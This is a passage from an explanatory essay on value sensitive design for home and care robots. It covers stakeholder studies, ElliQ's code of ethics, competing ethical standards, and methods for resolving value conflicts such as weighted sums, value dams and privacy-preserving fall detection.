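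Some values were only loosely based on the notes. A single note about whether robot feedback is even good became two values, "meaningful feedback" and "acceptance". Some of the answers also came from the story. In it, Tim says that practising with the robot feels safe, and he worries that people will notice his rehearsed manner. Participants then listed safety as a benefit and less natural behaviour as a risk. Poprcova and colleagues say the next step is to involve people who have social anxiety. Until then, the list is most useful as a set of questions to ask them.

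Experts may also rank values differently from users. Zhong and Schmiedel describe another study from 2022, by Kim, Park and Ryu, in which focus groups of carers and care recipients produced ten values, including autonomy, independent living and competent care. Specialists from the care and robotics industries then ranked technological innovation and benefits to labour and health at the top, and autonomy lower down. The emphasis on innovation is unsurprising from people who sell robots and care, but a company that consulted only them would start with very different priorities from Draper and Sorell's.

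In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) drew on the research literature, a much larger body of expert opinion. They searched four databases for English-language papers from 2006 to 2023 on values or ethics and social robots in health care, education or the home. They selected 43 of the 734 papers that remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit the search, and sorted 235 passages from them into themes. Six specialists in the ethics and philosophy of technology then helped them revise the themes into eight values: agency, autonomy, connectedness, dignity, equity, privacy, virtue and welfare.

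The specialists distinguished agency, meaning physical freedom and practical independence, from autonomy, meaning making up one's own mind without outside influence. Each value covers several topics, 26 in all, which include both hopes and fears. Connectedness, for example, includes the hope that a robot will help people call their families and the fear that its company will make families feel less need to check on them. The list shows what researchers write about, and only 25 of the 43 papers included an empirical study. Draper and Sorell's focus groups are among them, so any agreement between the review and that study is not fully independent support for either.

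Abbo and colleagues turned the list into the HRI Value Compass, a free web tool for researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI). A designer first answers questions about who will use the robot, where, when and why. The tool then shows the eight values, each with topics, prompts and references to the literature. One prompt under independence is whether the robot helps the user to do things without human assistance. At the end, the tool displays all the designer's answers together.

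In a pilot study, 20 researchers and students in the field each applied the tool to two invented scenarios. On average, they rated their agreement that it had helped them find values they would otherwise have missed at 4.05 out of 5, but their agreement that they would use it in their own studies at only 2.90. They found the work mentally demanding, and they gave the tool a usability score of 68 out of 100, about average for digital tools. No comparison group worked without the tool, so the study did not test whether it actually helped. Another 26 people signed up but did not finish, and those who disliked the tool may have been more likely to stop.

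### Outside North America and Western Europe

Abbo and colleagues report that all 43 papers came from researchers working in North America or Western Europe. The people studied came from the same regions, apart from some in Brazil and China. The six specialists were also based in Europe. The tool therefore reflects a largely Western view of what can go wrong with a robot, as its developers acknowledge.

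Studies from other places rarely ask the same questions. *A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care robots* describes a 48-item survey in Japan, Ireland and Finland, covering familiarity with robots, the functions people expected and the uses they found ethically acceptable. *Empowering older adults with home-care robots*, a summary from SeAMK, a Finnish university of applied sciences, reports that a different factor influenced the use of robots in each country. In Japan it was convenience, in Finland it was design, and in Ireland it was notifying family and support staff when something unexpected happened to an older person.

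The survey measured what went along with willingness to use a robot, not how people in each country rank their values. A Finn who would turn down an ugly robot may still care more about privacy than about looks. Respondents were also judging pictures of robots, and the definition of a robot was broad enough to include monitoring systems. Still, if the Irish result holds, Claire's wish for alerts might meet less resistance in Dublin than a designer in Helsinki would expect.

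Two studies examined robots meant to support *ikigai*, a Japanese term for meaning in life. For *'Ikigai' Robots*, Randall, Kamino and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten family carers in Japan. The carers worried mainly about the older person's physical health and gave loneliness less priority, although they could see that older people themselves worried about it. In a separate study, Randall, Kamino and colleagues (2023) showed older people in Japan a video of the robot. The participants were likely to adopt a home robot only if it would help them in many ways. Those likeliest to want one seemed to be people who already had the most meaning in their lives and were happiest with their friendships and leisure, rather than the lonely people for whom companies design companion robots.

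The gap between carers and older people in Japan resembles one that Draper and Sorell found in Europe, where older people and informal carers discussed social connectedness but it was not prominent among paid carers. The carers who overlooked it were relatives in Japan and professionals in Europe, and ten interviews are too few to show whether culture explains the difference. In *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, AboJabel and Abo-Rass (2025) note that most studies of family carers' attitudes come from East Asian or Western societies. They interviewed 20 Arab carers, all Muslim, to begin to correct that imbalance.

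### Imagined robots and real ones

People's attitudes to robots may depend on whether they have met one and whether they need care. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* cites a review by Savela and colleagues, who found that studies with actual robots were more likely to report positive attitudes than studies with hypothetical ones. The paper also found less aversion among people who depend on care. What a healthy person of 60 says when asked to imagine needing a robot may therefore not predict what she will want at 85.

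Carers do not seem to be reliable stand-ins for older people either. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, professional carers and older people living in the community gave their opinions after interacting with a robot. The older people rated it significantly higher than the carers did, both as a companion and as an assistant. They were also more positive about a robot watching someone's behaviour to detect falls or signs of illness, a kind of monitoring that ethicists often expect older people to resent.

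A single meeting is very different from daily life. In co-design, researchers treat users as partners who propose and test ideas over several sessions, instead of only answering questions. In *Long-Term Co-Design Guidelines* (2021), Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a 12-month co-design project to advise other researchers. Their poster *How would you design a social robot?* (2021) lists the project's stages. After a first interview, the older adults who took part told stories, made art, hosted a robot, built rapid prototypes and wrote design guidelines, and then gave a final interview.

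*Promising directions for human-robot interactions defined by older adults* (2024) compares what 28 participants, aged 70 to 94 and from three US states, said at the beginning and end of the project. By the end they understood the robot better and were more certain how they wanted it to behave. They welcomed reminders and help with scheduling, but were less open to sharing sensitive information or having the robot track them, because they were concerned about surveillance. Most reacted so badly to the idea of a robot that helps with money that the researchers dropped the topic, which they could not have done with a fixed questionnaire.

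This wariness of tracking need not contradict the enthusiasm for detecting falls in the study of humanoid robots, because the two groups were answering different questions. Someone can want a robot to notice that she has fallen and still not want a record of when she gets up at night. The project cannot establish that living with a robot made the Americans warier. Only three quarters of them gave the final interview, partly because the COVID-19 pandemic had begun. The format had also changed, at the participants' request, from spoken questions to cards to sort into "yes", "maybe" and "no", and sorting cards may make people sound more decided.

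A clearer advantage of long projects is that participants learn enough to make useful suggestions. Hsu, Stafford and colleagues found that older people on long-running design panels gained competence and confidence, and could then give designers practical advice. But the panel also becomes less like the general public. People who will spend a year designing robots are probably more curious about them than most people are, and by the end they know far more.

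People with dementia are largely missing from these studies, even though many robots for care homes are meant for them. The intended user in Draper and Sorell's project was a cognitively able older person, and Zhong and Schmiedel obtained informed consent from everyone who took part, which a person with advanced dementia could not give. Yet the hardest disagreement in the nursing home, over walking back alone, was about residents who cannot judge danger, and other people spoke for them. Zhong and Schmiedel mention two studies of ethical concerns about robots in dementia care. One asked only researchers and professionals, while the other also asked older people and their families.

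When a person can no longer explain what matters to her, a designer has to rely on what relatives remember and on how she behaves when the robot approaches, and both can mislead. A woman who guarded her privacy all her life may now reach out to anything that speaks kindly to her. Interviewing her daughter would not settle whether the robot should respect her earlier wish for privacy or her apparent wish for company now.

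## Whose values should count

Joan, Claire, Peter and the manufacturer each have some claim to decide how the robot in Joan's kitchen behaves. The manufacturer builds the robot and is responsible for its faults, Claire pays for it, Joan lives with it, and Peter never agreed to it. A researcher could interview all of them and record their values accurately, but that would not settle whose values should take priority. Some philosophers add that even a fair hearing for everyone would not be enough, because people can value the wrong things.

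### Developers

Developers already settle most of these questions in practice, because somebody has to program what a robot does when a visitor sits down or its user skips a pill. They also know what the hardware can do, and they may be the only people who notice a problem before the product goes on sale.

In *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots*, Cheon and Su searched life-story interviews with roboticists for values and found very few. The interviews came from an oral history of robotics run by the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, a professional body. From more than 90 pioneers, Cheon and Su picked the 27 who had worked on at least one humanoid robot. Safety came up by far the most, and it usually meant that the robot must not injure the person next to it. Reliability, transparency and human dignity also appeared.

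Cheon and Su explain this partly by how people entered the field. Seventeen of the 27 had not planned to become roboticists. Ten entered the field by chance, and seven moved into it from related research. Most joined a project to work on one part of a robot, such as its vision or fingers, and one recalled that every specialist on the team thought their own part was the most important. Many were drawn to humanoids as a way to study human movement, language or intelligence. That is a respectable reason to build a robot, but it doesn't particularly help an engineer understand what an 82-year-old wants from one.

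Cheon and Su acknowledge that what roboticists left out of their oral histories is weak evidence, because the interviewers were asking about careers. Pioneers of humanoid research may also think differently from the teams who now sell companions and toys. Still, the interviews suggest that if a company leaves the choice of values to its engineers, they will attend to physical safety but consider privacy and dignity only if somebody raises them. Cheon and Su recommend design workshops with people who are not usually invited, such as children, lawyers and judges. One roboticist had noticed that adults try to make a robot fail, whereas children work out what it can't do and adapt their play.

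### ElliQ's code of ethics

Intuition Robotics has at least written its values down. Its founder drafted a set of principles in 2016, before the company had a product, and the team revised them as problems came up in development. Berlinger and colleagues reprint and analyse the principles in a preprint dated 1 August 2026 from the Hastings Center for Bioethics, an American research institute. Two of the seven authors, chief executive and co-founder Dor Skuler and product lead Gili Ilan, work for the company. Berlinger and colleagues disclose this, and that two of them wrote or contributed to the documents they examine.

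The code has six principles:

| Principle | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| Agent transparency and authenticity | ElliQ never passes itself off as human and is open about what it can and cannot do |
| Benevolence and user well-being (added in 2026) | ElliQ acts in the user's best interest, and the user's wishes govern its unprompted suggestions "when possible" |
| Trustful relationship | The company never exploits the relationship to sell more products or services |
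| Human connection first | ElliQ encourages contact with other people and limits its approaches to the user each day |
| Transparency and control of private data | ElliQ shares data only with the user's explicit and specific permission |
| Etiquette and dignity | ElliQ takes account of who is in the room and is careful with sensitive subjects such as medical details |

The company's fifth principle is that a relative who pays has no claim to the user's data, an issue Skuler calls a question of the AI's loyalty. The user also decides on goals that relatives propose. If a relative proposes that she walk more, ElliQ puts the idea to her and promotes it only if she agrees. If she connects the robot to her health professionals, they can set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions. Under these rules, Claire could suggest goals for Joan but not impose them, and she would hear about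 Joan's bad nights only with Joan's permission. This could cost the company money, since a disappointed relative may cancel the subscription.

However, the code has no rule for cases where a user wants something that is bad for her. In the introduction, the company promises that the user's wishes will guide every interaction and decision, but the second principle commits ElliQ to her best interest and to following her wishes only "when possible". Permission can also mean little in practice. Someone could agree in January to let a care provider see the score that ElliQ calculates from ordinary chats, and not realise in June that her chats are still being scored.

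Skuler has written that the team began by asking "What kind of AI would we trust to live alongside our own parents?" This is a good question, but it takes the point of view of a son or daughter. Joan might instead ask what kind of machine she would trust to live with her and talk to her daughter.

The ban on upselling addresses a serious danger. Berlinger and colleagues point out that a user who received sales pitches from her companion could come to doubt the motives behind all its advice. But the company applies the ban to its relationship with the user, and the code does not mention marketing to relatives. The company could still use her mother's fondness for the robot to try to sell Claire a more expensive plan. The same principle describes ElliQ's companionship as free from commercial interests, which is hard to take literally when the company charges a monthly fee for it.

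According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, ElliQ's most intrusive way of approaching its user is to turn towards them and start talking, while a gentler one is to switch on a light or flash something on the screen. The code limits these overtures but gives no number, so nobody outside the company can check whether a robot has exceeded the limit. Berlinger and colleagues read the principle as a rejection of metrics and marketing that put interaction with an AI companion above interaction with people. Yet on a web page that also summarises the code, Intuition Robotics advertises more than 55 daily interactions per user, against 6.3 for ChatGPT and 2.8 for Alexa. These figures do not prove a breach, since an interaction may be a "good morning" or a suggestion to ring a friend, and the user may have started it. But a company that advertises a high count has a reason to set a high limit.

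A code does not show how a company behaves. Berlinger and colleagues analysed three company documents, one of them an unpublished description of ElliQ's character. They did not examine conversation logs or complaints, or interview users. They write that ethical principles should be more than "the right words on a website". Skuler preferred a code to an internal "ethics police" that would have to approve every feature. That may suit a small company, but it leaves enforcement to the people whose work the code governs. Outside ethics committees seldom review products sold directly to consumers, although public agencies did review ElliQ before hosting pilots. Even a long-established professional code can omit something basic. The American Medical Association adopted its code in 1847 but did not specify honesty towards patients until the 1980s.

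### Buyers and carers

Claire's claim rests on more than money, because if Joan falls and the robot fails to notice, Claire is the one who drives for three hours and wonders what she should have done. Paid carers are often responsible for the user's safety too, and they know things about care that engineers don't. Emmer De Albuquerque Green (2026) argues in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* that technology companies are adopting the language of care and should not define care without the people who give and receive it. After two years of work with that community at the University of Oxford, she concluded that we can't describe responsible technology in care until we decide what we value about care itself.

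But buyers do not have to live with the robot's questions. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that ElliQ asks Anthony Niemiec every morning how he slept and keeps asking him questions through the day. A relative in Claire's position might receive a short update, while her mother answers all the questions used to produce it. One more daily check is no burden to the buyer, so buyers will tend to ask for too many.

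Paying for something also gives a person less authority than it may seem to. A daughter who pays her mother's telephone bill does not gain the right to listen to the calls. The case is different when the buyer is legally responsible for the user, as parents are for a five-year-old. It is different again when the buyer is a government. Washington State's Medicaid programme began paying for ElliQ in 2026, and a state that wants to keep people out of nursing homes may want this for their happiness, to save money, or both.

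### Users

Joan has the strongest stake because almost everything the robot does affects her, in her own home. If the designers misjudge its manner, Claire can hang up and Peter can go home, but Joan has to keep living with it. She is also the best judge of what makes a day go well for her, which is a good reason to give her the final word on most of the robot's behaviour. Most of the people interviewed in the studies described above would agree.

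However, many users of social robots are children or people with dementia. A six-year-old can tell whether Miko 3 is fun, but she can't weigh up what a company might do with a recording of her voice ten years later. Her parents have to decide that, and since they usually buy the robot too, she loses the protection of having someone other than the buyer decide. She can still have a say in what she does understand, and may have firm views on whether the robot should tell her mother a secret, for instance.

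People with dementia do not lose the ability to make every decision at once. A man who cannot understand a data agreement may still be able to decide that he wants silence at breakfast. ElliQ's code handles this badly. Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, promises to make sure that users truly understand what they are consenting to, but none of the code's six principles covers a user who no longer can. Read literally, the code would stop ElliQ from sharing any of such a user's information, even with her doctor. If someone else may consent for her, the code does not specify who. The company did not design ElliQ for dementia care, but it reports that users' relationships with the robot average more than 600 days, long enough for some users' memories to fail.

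A competent user's authority has limits too. Joan can agree to a recording of her own voice. She cannot agree on Peter's behalf.

### Bystanders and the public

Peter gets little from the robot and bears some of its risk. In their review, Abbo and colleagues found concerns about the invasion of bystanders' privacy, but ElliQ's code treats visitors mainly as people who might overhear. Its sixth principle should stop the robot from discussing Joan's tablets in front of Peter, but it does not give equivalent protection to what Peter says about his own illness. Berlinger and colleagues add in their commentary that ElliQ should treat other people with respect, but the code requires only the user's permission before data is shared.

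A robot can intrude on people's privacy even when it is tactful. Skuler told The Robot Report that a robot in the home should understand when a man is arguing with his wife and leave, or perhaps recognise a good moment to interrupt and ask about the dishes. To do either, the robot has to follow the argument, which the wife may never have agreed to.

If everyone affected has a claim, though, there are too many people to consider. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) observes that in theory everyone on Earth could be an indirect stakeholder. Researchers who use value sensitive design have therefore limited the group to people the technology significantly affects, but they decide for themselves who those people are. The paper warns that unexamined intuitions about whom to include have caused severe harm, often to already marginalised communities.

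It makes more sense to base each person's say on how the robot affects them than to give every visitor a veto, which would let a delivery driver deprive Joan of her companion. Peter can fairly insist that the robot not keep a record of what he says, but he should have no say in whether it tells jokes at breakfast.

The public has a different kind of claim, because taxpayers fund some of these robots and because widespread use may change what families and governments think they owe to older people. Suppose each family buys a robot for good reasons, and the local authority then cuts its home visits because everyone seems to have company. No buyer chose that result or could have prevented it alone. Only a collective decision, for example by a legislature, can take it into account. But most voters will not be living with the robot either, and they may prefer whatever costs least.

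### From what people value to what is valuable

Several critics of value sensitive design would say that even if a team gave each of these groups the hearing it deserved, it still would not have shown what the robot ought to do. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that the method cannot separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (Jacobs and Huldtgren, 2018) quotes and defends her. If every relative in a survey wanted to monitor their parents secretly, to conclude from this that secret monitoring is right would be to commit what Jacobs and Huldtgren call the naturalistic fallacy, which is to infer what people should value from what they do value.

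Manders-Huits also had practical doubts. People may not understand a new technology well enough to assess it. Two people who both say "privacy" may mean different things, and either may change their mind after using the product.

Some things researchers have recorded as values look odd. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* notes that some authors include morning tea and a walk in the woods. It recommends starting with moral values, which it defines as those that override others, and treating the rest only as factors in a trade-off. That would make the lists tidier, but moral values are hard to separate from the rest. In a nursing home, for example, when to have tea may be one of the few decisions a resident still makes for herself.

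Borning and Muller (2012), in *Next steps for value sensitive design*, argued that the method's supporters claimed too much, particularly about universal values. They asked researchers to tone down these claims, explain where their lists of values came from, report more of what participants said and be open about their own part in the work. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) also attributes to them the criticism that the method is biased towards Western, liberal and civic values.

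Friedman and her co-authors have changed their position on whether some values are universal. According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, they were vaguely open to the idea in the early 2000s, later became certain of it, and most recently declined to give a definitive answer. They also decline to adopt a single ethical theory, on the grounds that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement".

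Manders-Huits wanted the method to have more moral authority, while Borning and Muller thought its users already claimed more than was justified. A team that adopts an ethical theory answers the first objection but may strengthen the second, especially if the theory comes from Kant or Mill.

Supporters can reply that they never meant to accept whatever stakeholders say. Delft Design for Values, a Dutch research institute, says its approach examines whether stakeholders' values are morally acceptable, as well as aiming for social acceptance. Van de Poel makes the same point in warning about sincerely held prejudice. This reply is fair, but nobody can judge whether a value is acceptable without some standard, and the critics want to know which one.

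### Five possible standards

Jacobs and Huldtgren want the team to name an ethical theory at the start and stick to it. They think the most general theories are too abstract, because "maximise overall happiness" does not tell an engineer what to do about a microphone. Reasoning from one settled case to the next does not work well either, because it hides the principle that makes two cases alike. They prefer principles in between, such as respect for autonomy, which people can accept even if they disagree about the foundations of morality. The team then makes the principle specific by stating who must do what, when and how. "Respect autonomy" might become "ask Joan before telling Claire anything about her health, unless Joan is on the floor and does not answer". When two rules conflict, the team weighs them against each other.

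This would make a team's reasoning easier to criticise, which is valuable. But Jacobs and Huldtgren concede that people weigh principles differently, and they let practitioners choose their theory. A company could pick one that stresses welfare if it wants to sell alerts to relatives, or one that stresses consent if it wants to collect data. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) favours virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Manders-Huits and a colleague suggested making someone on the team a "values advocate". *Ethics and Values in Design* describes the advocate's role as clarifying values and deliberately building them into the product. The advocate would need unusual independence to do this if the company were paying them.

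Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's **capabilities approach** offers a more definite standard, namely what a person is actually able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play, affiliation with other people, practical reason (planning one's own life) and control over one's environment. *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* (2026) reports that Jacobs used this list as the moral standard for "capability sensitive design". *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* describes three faults in the older method that capability sensitive design is meant to correct: practitioners hide their own voice, accept stakeholders' values without question, and cannot justify their trade-offs.

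This standard suits social robots mainly because it does not depend on what users can say. A woman with advanced dementia cannot rank privacy against company, but a designer can still ask whether the robot makes her more able to be with other people or to enjoy herself. The standard also helps when someone has been lonely for so long that she no longer expects visitors and tells an interviewer that she is content.

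Capabilities can also conflict. An alert to Claire protects Joan's bodily health but reduces her control over her own home. An extended version, CSD-Cascade, deals with this by looking at how capabilities affect one another, distinguishing a "corrosive disadvantage", which leads to further losses, from a "fertile functioning", which leads to further gains. A broken hip is a plausible example of the first, since someone who breaks a hip can lose her mobility, then her outings and then her friends. That would justify treating falls as a special case, as the focus groups in Draper and Sorell's study did. But *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap*, which takes capability sensitive design to design experts, describes value sensitive design as hard to apply in concrete projects, and a list of ten capabilities does not obviously make it easier.

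**Human rights** have the advantage that the design team did not write them and cannot drop them when they become inconvenient. They also apply equally to Peter and Joan. *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* argues that all the rights and protections people ordinarily assume with one another should apply when they deal with robots. This rule works well in some cases. For example, a considerate human aide knocks before entering a bathroom, so a robot should do something equivalent. It works less well for a robot's memory. Peter has no right to make a human guest forget his illness, but a guest would not leave a recording of it on a company's server. Rights also mostly set a minimum, so they would not help a team decide how much the robot should talk in the evenings.

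If people will never agree on the substance, perhaps they can agree on **fair procedures**. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* proposes a procedural ethics based on capabilities. In procedural ethics generally, a decision is legitimate if those affected could take part, hear the reasons and object without fear. This suits Joan and Claire, who disagree but are both reasonable, and who might settle on an alert after two missed tablets in a row. It is much less help to someone who can't argue her case, or to a resident who depends on the staff she is negotiating with. It also depends on who is invited. Basing the procedure on capabilities may help, since it directs attention to what people need before they can take part.

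**Design justice** starts from that imbalance. Its best-known statement, Sasha Costanza-Chock's 2020 book *Design Justice*, examines who benefits from a design and who is burdened by it, and argues for giving a leading role to people whom designers usually overlook. Feminist writers on robotics ask related questions about gender and power. They have had little influence on the field so far. Only one of the 43 papers that Abbo and colleagues reviewed had feminism as its topic.

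ElliQ shows why such questions matter. Its persona is friendly, encouraging and helpful, and Berlinger and colleagues call the robot "she" to reflect its voice and persona. A feminist critic might ask why a helper who never tires or complains should sound like a woman, and what users learn from it about who owes care to whom. The same critic might also notice a low-paid home aide in Joan's kitchen, who works within range of the microphones and can hardly ask her employer's client to switch the robot off.

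The aide's position also shows the difficulty of giving priority to those with the least power. Joan has less power than the manufacturer and perhaps less than Claire, but more than the aide. People with little power can also want something unjust. Joan might ask the robot to watch the aide because she distrusts foreigners. Supporters of design justice could answer that priority means a leading part in the discussion, not automatic obedience. Understood that way, giving priority to the least powerful usefully corrects how companies normally choose whom to consult, but one of the other standards is still needed to judge what people ask for.

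### Is "human-centred" a Western idea?

All these standards may share a bias towards the individual. Human-centred design usually focuses on one person, with her own preferences, data and consent form. When Intuition Robotics promises users "complete control over their personal data", it treats the news that Joan is unwell as belonging to Joan alone.

On one influential reading of Confucian ethics, a person is first of all a parent, child, spouse or friend, and living well means fulfilling those roles well. Claire's wish to know about her mother's health would then be part of being a daughter, rather than an outside interest competing with Joan's, and Joan might have a corresponding duty not to leave Claire worrying. A designer who took this view would ask how the robot affects their relationship. It might take over the nagging about tablets, making Claire's visits more enjoyable, or it might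 give her an excuse to visit less. The southern African idea of *ubuntu*, that a person is a person through other people, raises similar questions. Care ethics does too, and because it developed largely in North America and Europe, "Western" is not a very accurate name for the individualism that critics have in mind.

Culture may also affect what people think a robot is. One roboticist in Cheon and Su's study said that most Japanese people accept the idea of *kokoro*, roughly heart or mind, in an artificial thing, while Americans and Europeans find it very difficult. This is one engineer's broad generalisation, but Cheon and Su also found that nearly all the roboticists who defined a robot did so in technical terms, such as control and mobility. They argue that definitions should make room for cultural and spiritual ideas. If they are right, ElliQ's reminders to users that it is only a robot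 may be less culturally neutral than its makers suppose.

Defenders of autonomy can reasonably reply that respecting a person's decisions does not require her to make them alone. Philosophers who write about "relational autonomy" hold that people form their aims and act on them with the help of others. Joan can decide to leave her medical affairs to Claire. A robot that asks Joan first therefore still permits a family-centred arrangement, but one that reports everything to Claire by default denies Joan privacy. People within a culture also disagree, as the gap between Japanese carers and older people over loneliness suggests. An appeal to family harmony can in practice let the most powerful relative decide.

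Friedman and a colleague offered another reply in 2003, that some values are universal but take different forms in different cultures. Manders-Huits doubted that this solves the problem. Almost any society can endorse human dignity, including one that thinks dignity requires women to obey men, so the value they all share may have little content.

The argument from consent seems stronger, because asking the older person gives her a choice without assuming what she will choose. But asking is not neutral, because a robot that asks a mother whether her daughter may know she is ill presents as optional something that both of them may regard as a duty. A designer could reduce this problem by having the robot ask the whole family on the first day, and then ask the mother again a week later, when she is alone.

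## What to do when values conflict

Even a family that answers every question honestly can want incompatible things from a robot. Designers can settle some of these conflicts during design, for example by deciding whether the robot has a camera. Other conflicts arise only in use. When Joan refuses her tablet, the right response depends on what the medicine is for, how long she has gone without it, and whether she is busy or confused. Designers can't know this in advance, so they have to give the robot a way of deciding.

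### Ranking and weighing

The simplest method at the design stage is a strict ranking. The team puts the values in order, and a lower value counts only when the options tie on everything above it. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known example. A robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless that breaks the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the first two. Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, point out that Asimov himself exposed the weakness of this ranking in a 1976 story, in which bullies order a robot to dismantle itself. The robot has to comply, because obedience ranks above self-protection and it could not resist without hurting them.

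In a home, a strict ranking of values fails because a trivial gain in the top value outweighs any loss in the values below it. With safety first, the robot should wake Joan every hour to check that she is breathing. With autonomy first, it should leave her on the kitchen floor after a fall if she once told it never to call anyone. Draper and Sorell's focus groups refused to follow the ranking at this point. A team can add exceptions for falls and strokes, but soon most decisions depend on the exceptions.

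Programmers often rank values without meaning to. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues note in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* that a robot's priorities may be just the order in which somebody listed its plans in a file. They accept that this usually works for a robot with a very limited task. But a companion robot for an older person has several unrelated tasks, and each may need different priorities. They observe that priorities can differ even within one task, since a person should be free to decide whether to order a pizza but not how much to pay for it.

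A weighted sum, which Landuyt's navigation software used to compare paths, allows a large gain in one value to make up for a small loss in another. Suppose the team considers three ways of responding when Joan misses a tablet and scores them from 0 to 10 for safety and autonomy. If safety has weight w and autonomy has the rest, then:

total = w × safety + (1 − w) × autonomy

All the numbers in this table are invented.

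| Response | Safety | Autonomy | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert Claire at once | 9 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.5 | **7.6** |
| Ask Joan, and alert Claire only if she agrees | 6 | 8 | 7.6 | **7.0** | 6.4 |
| Tell nobody | 1 | 10 | **8.2** | 5.5 | 2.8 |

Each response is best at one of the three weights. The robot tells nobody when safety's weight is below about 0.29, asks Joan when it is between 0.29 and 0.67, and alerts Claire when it is higher. The facts about the tablets are the same throughout, so whoever sets the weight makes the decision. The section "Whose values should count" discusses who that should be.

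The scores are just as easy to dispute. At a weight of 0.6, asking Joan beats alerting Claire by 6.8 to 6.2. But a nurse who knows that Joan often ignores the robot might lower the safety score for asking her from 6 to 4, and alerting Claire would then win by 6.2 to 5.6. A team should at least try a range of weights and scores before it trusts the result. If the same option wins across that range, disagreement about the exact numbers matters less.

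A weighted sum also allows a large enough gain in one value to make up for any loss in another. Enough points for safety, for example, would justify a camera in the shower despite the loss of privacy. A team can prevent this by setting a minimum for each value, though somebody then has to choose the minimum. Umbrello and van de Poel do this in effect when they treat some values as constraints.

### Value dams and flows

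Both methods can override a few people who object very strongly. Jessica Miller, Batya Friedman and Gavin Jancke proposed a remedy in *Value tensions in design* (2007), a study of software that a corporation's staff used to share knowledge. The team drops any feature that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose, called a value dam, and tries to include any feature that a large share want, called a value flow. The reason for dropping value dams is practical as well as moral, since a few determined objectors can stop a shared system from working.

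Suppose a manufacturer surveys 100 older people, relatives, home aides and regular visitors. Seventy of them want relatives to be able to look through the robot's camera at any time, but eight strongly oppose it. If the team has set the dam at 5 per cent strong opposition, it removes the feature. Under a majority vote or an average rating, the team would probably have kept the feature, and the people in front of the camera would have had to accept it.

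Someone again has to choose the threshold, and raising it to 10 per cent would allow the camera. In a study of 20 people, one person makes up 5 per cent, so a single vehement relative could block an alarm that would save lives. The count also gives everyone equal weight, although eight home aides who would work in front of the camera every day have a better claim to block it than eight people who visit once a year. If no home aides took the survey, their objections will not be counted at all.

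The value dams and flows method rules out options that some people strongly oppose, so it has no answer when every option meets strong opposition. For example, eight people may refuse a robot with a camera while six others refuse one that can't check on someone after a fall. The method would then rule out the robot both with and without the camera. The team has to find another way to detect falls or go back to deciding whose objection matters more.

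### Designing the conflict away

Finding another way, when one is available, is often the best answer because nobody has to lose. The Korean bathroom robot mentioned earlier shows both the appeal and the limits of this approach. *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes the development of Dori, a wheeled teddy bear robot for frail people living at home. The researchers put two dilemmas to 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical staff. In one, Mr A has nearly fallen twice and leaves the bathroom door open so the robot can watch him, but he does not want it to watch him undress.

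The participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Question | Care workers | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Is the robot's observation closer to an affront to dignity (1) or to treatment (7)? | 6.05 | 4.88 |
| If he asks it to stop filming, should it continue (1) or stop at once (7)? | 3.82 | 5.28 |
| Which matters more, his privacy (1) or detecting falls (7)? | 6.41 | 5.48 |
| Is telling his family about his bowel movements a serious intrusion (1) or not (7)? | 5.82 | 4.72 |

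All four differences were statistically significant, and the largest was over whether the robot should stop filming when the older person asks. But both groups leaned towards putting fall detection ahead of privacy and towards letting the older person or a guardian change the privacy settings.

The team's solution is to track joints without storing pictures, using software called MediaPipe Pose. It finds 33 points on the body in each camera image, and Dori uses 17 of them. The program compares each joint's position with its average over the previous four images and registers movement if the difference exceeds a threshold. A second program fits the points to a jointed 3D figure, in which a sudden change in hip angle, for example, can indicate a fall. The user can set the robot to record only that someone fell or took medicine.

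Saving joint positions instead of pictures improves privacy, because a hacker or a curious relative cannot look at a picture that the robot never saved. But Mr A objected to the robot watching him undress, and the camera still points at him while he does. Saving joint positions also doesn't settle whether the robot should obey when he tells it to stop, so Kim and colleagues wrote a rule for that. If he says "Turn off the camera", the robot, Dori, explains why it is watching and asks again. If he repeats his refusal, it switches the camera off. When Dori is carrying out a carer's task, it may ask up to three times.

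No one in Mr A's position took part in the study. Kim and colleagues questioned only professionals and assumed that an older person's goals would match the family's. Because Dori was taking over part of the care workers' role, they based the robot's ethical settings on the answers from that group, which was less inclined to let Mr A stop the filming. The team left trials in older people's homes for later, so it is unknown whether he would find a teddy bear more dignified than a camera if the bear tried up to three times to persuade him.

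Other engineers have removed the camera. *P2MFDS* (2025) combines radar with a vibration sensor in the bathroom, and *Privacy-Preserving Bathroom Monitoring for Elderly Emergencies Using PIR and LiDAR Sensors* (2025) uses infrared and laser sensors to detect falls and long periods without movement. These designs address Mr A's actual objection much better, but they can be less accurate. *P2MFDS* notes that sudden temperature changes disturb infrared systems, which is a problem in a room with a shower, and it combines two sensors partly to overcome such faults.

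Even with a perfect sensor, someone must still decide who receives the alarm. A radar that produces no image of Joan can still record that she was in the bathroom four times last night, and she and Claire may disagree about sharing that information as much as they would about sharing a photograph. Redesign works best when people object to the means, such as the camera, and helps little when they object to somebody else knowing the result.

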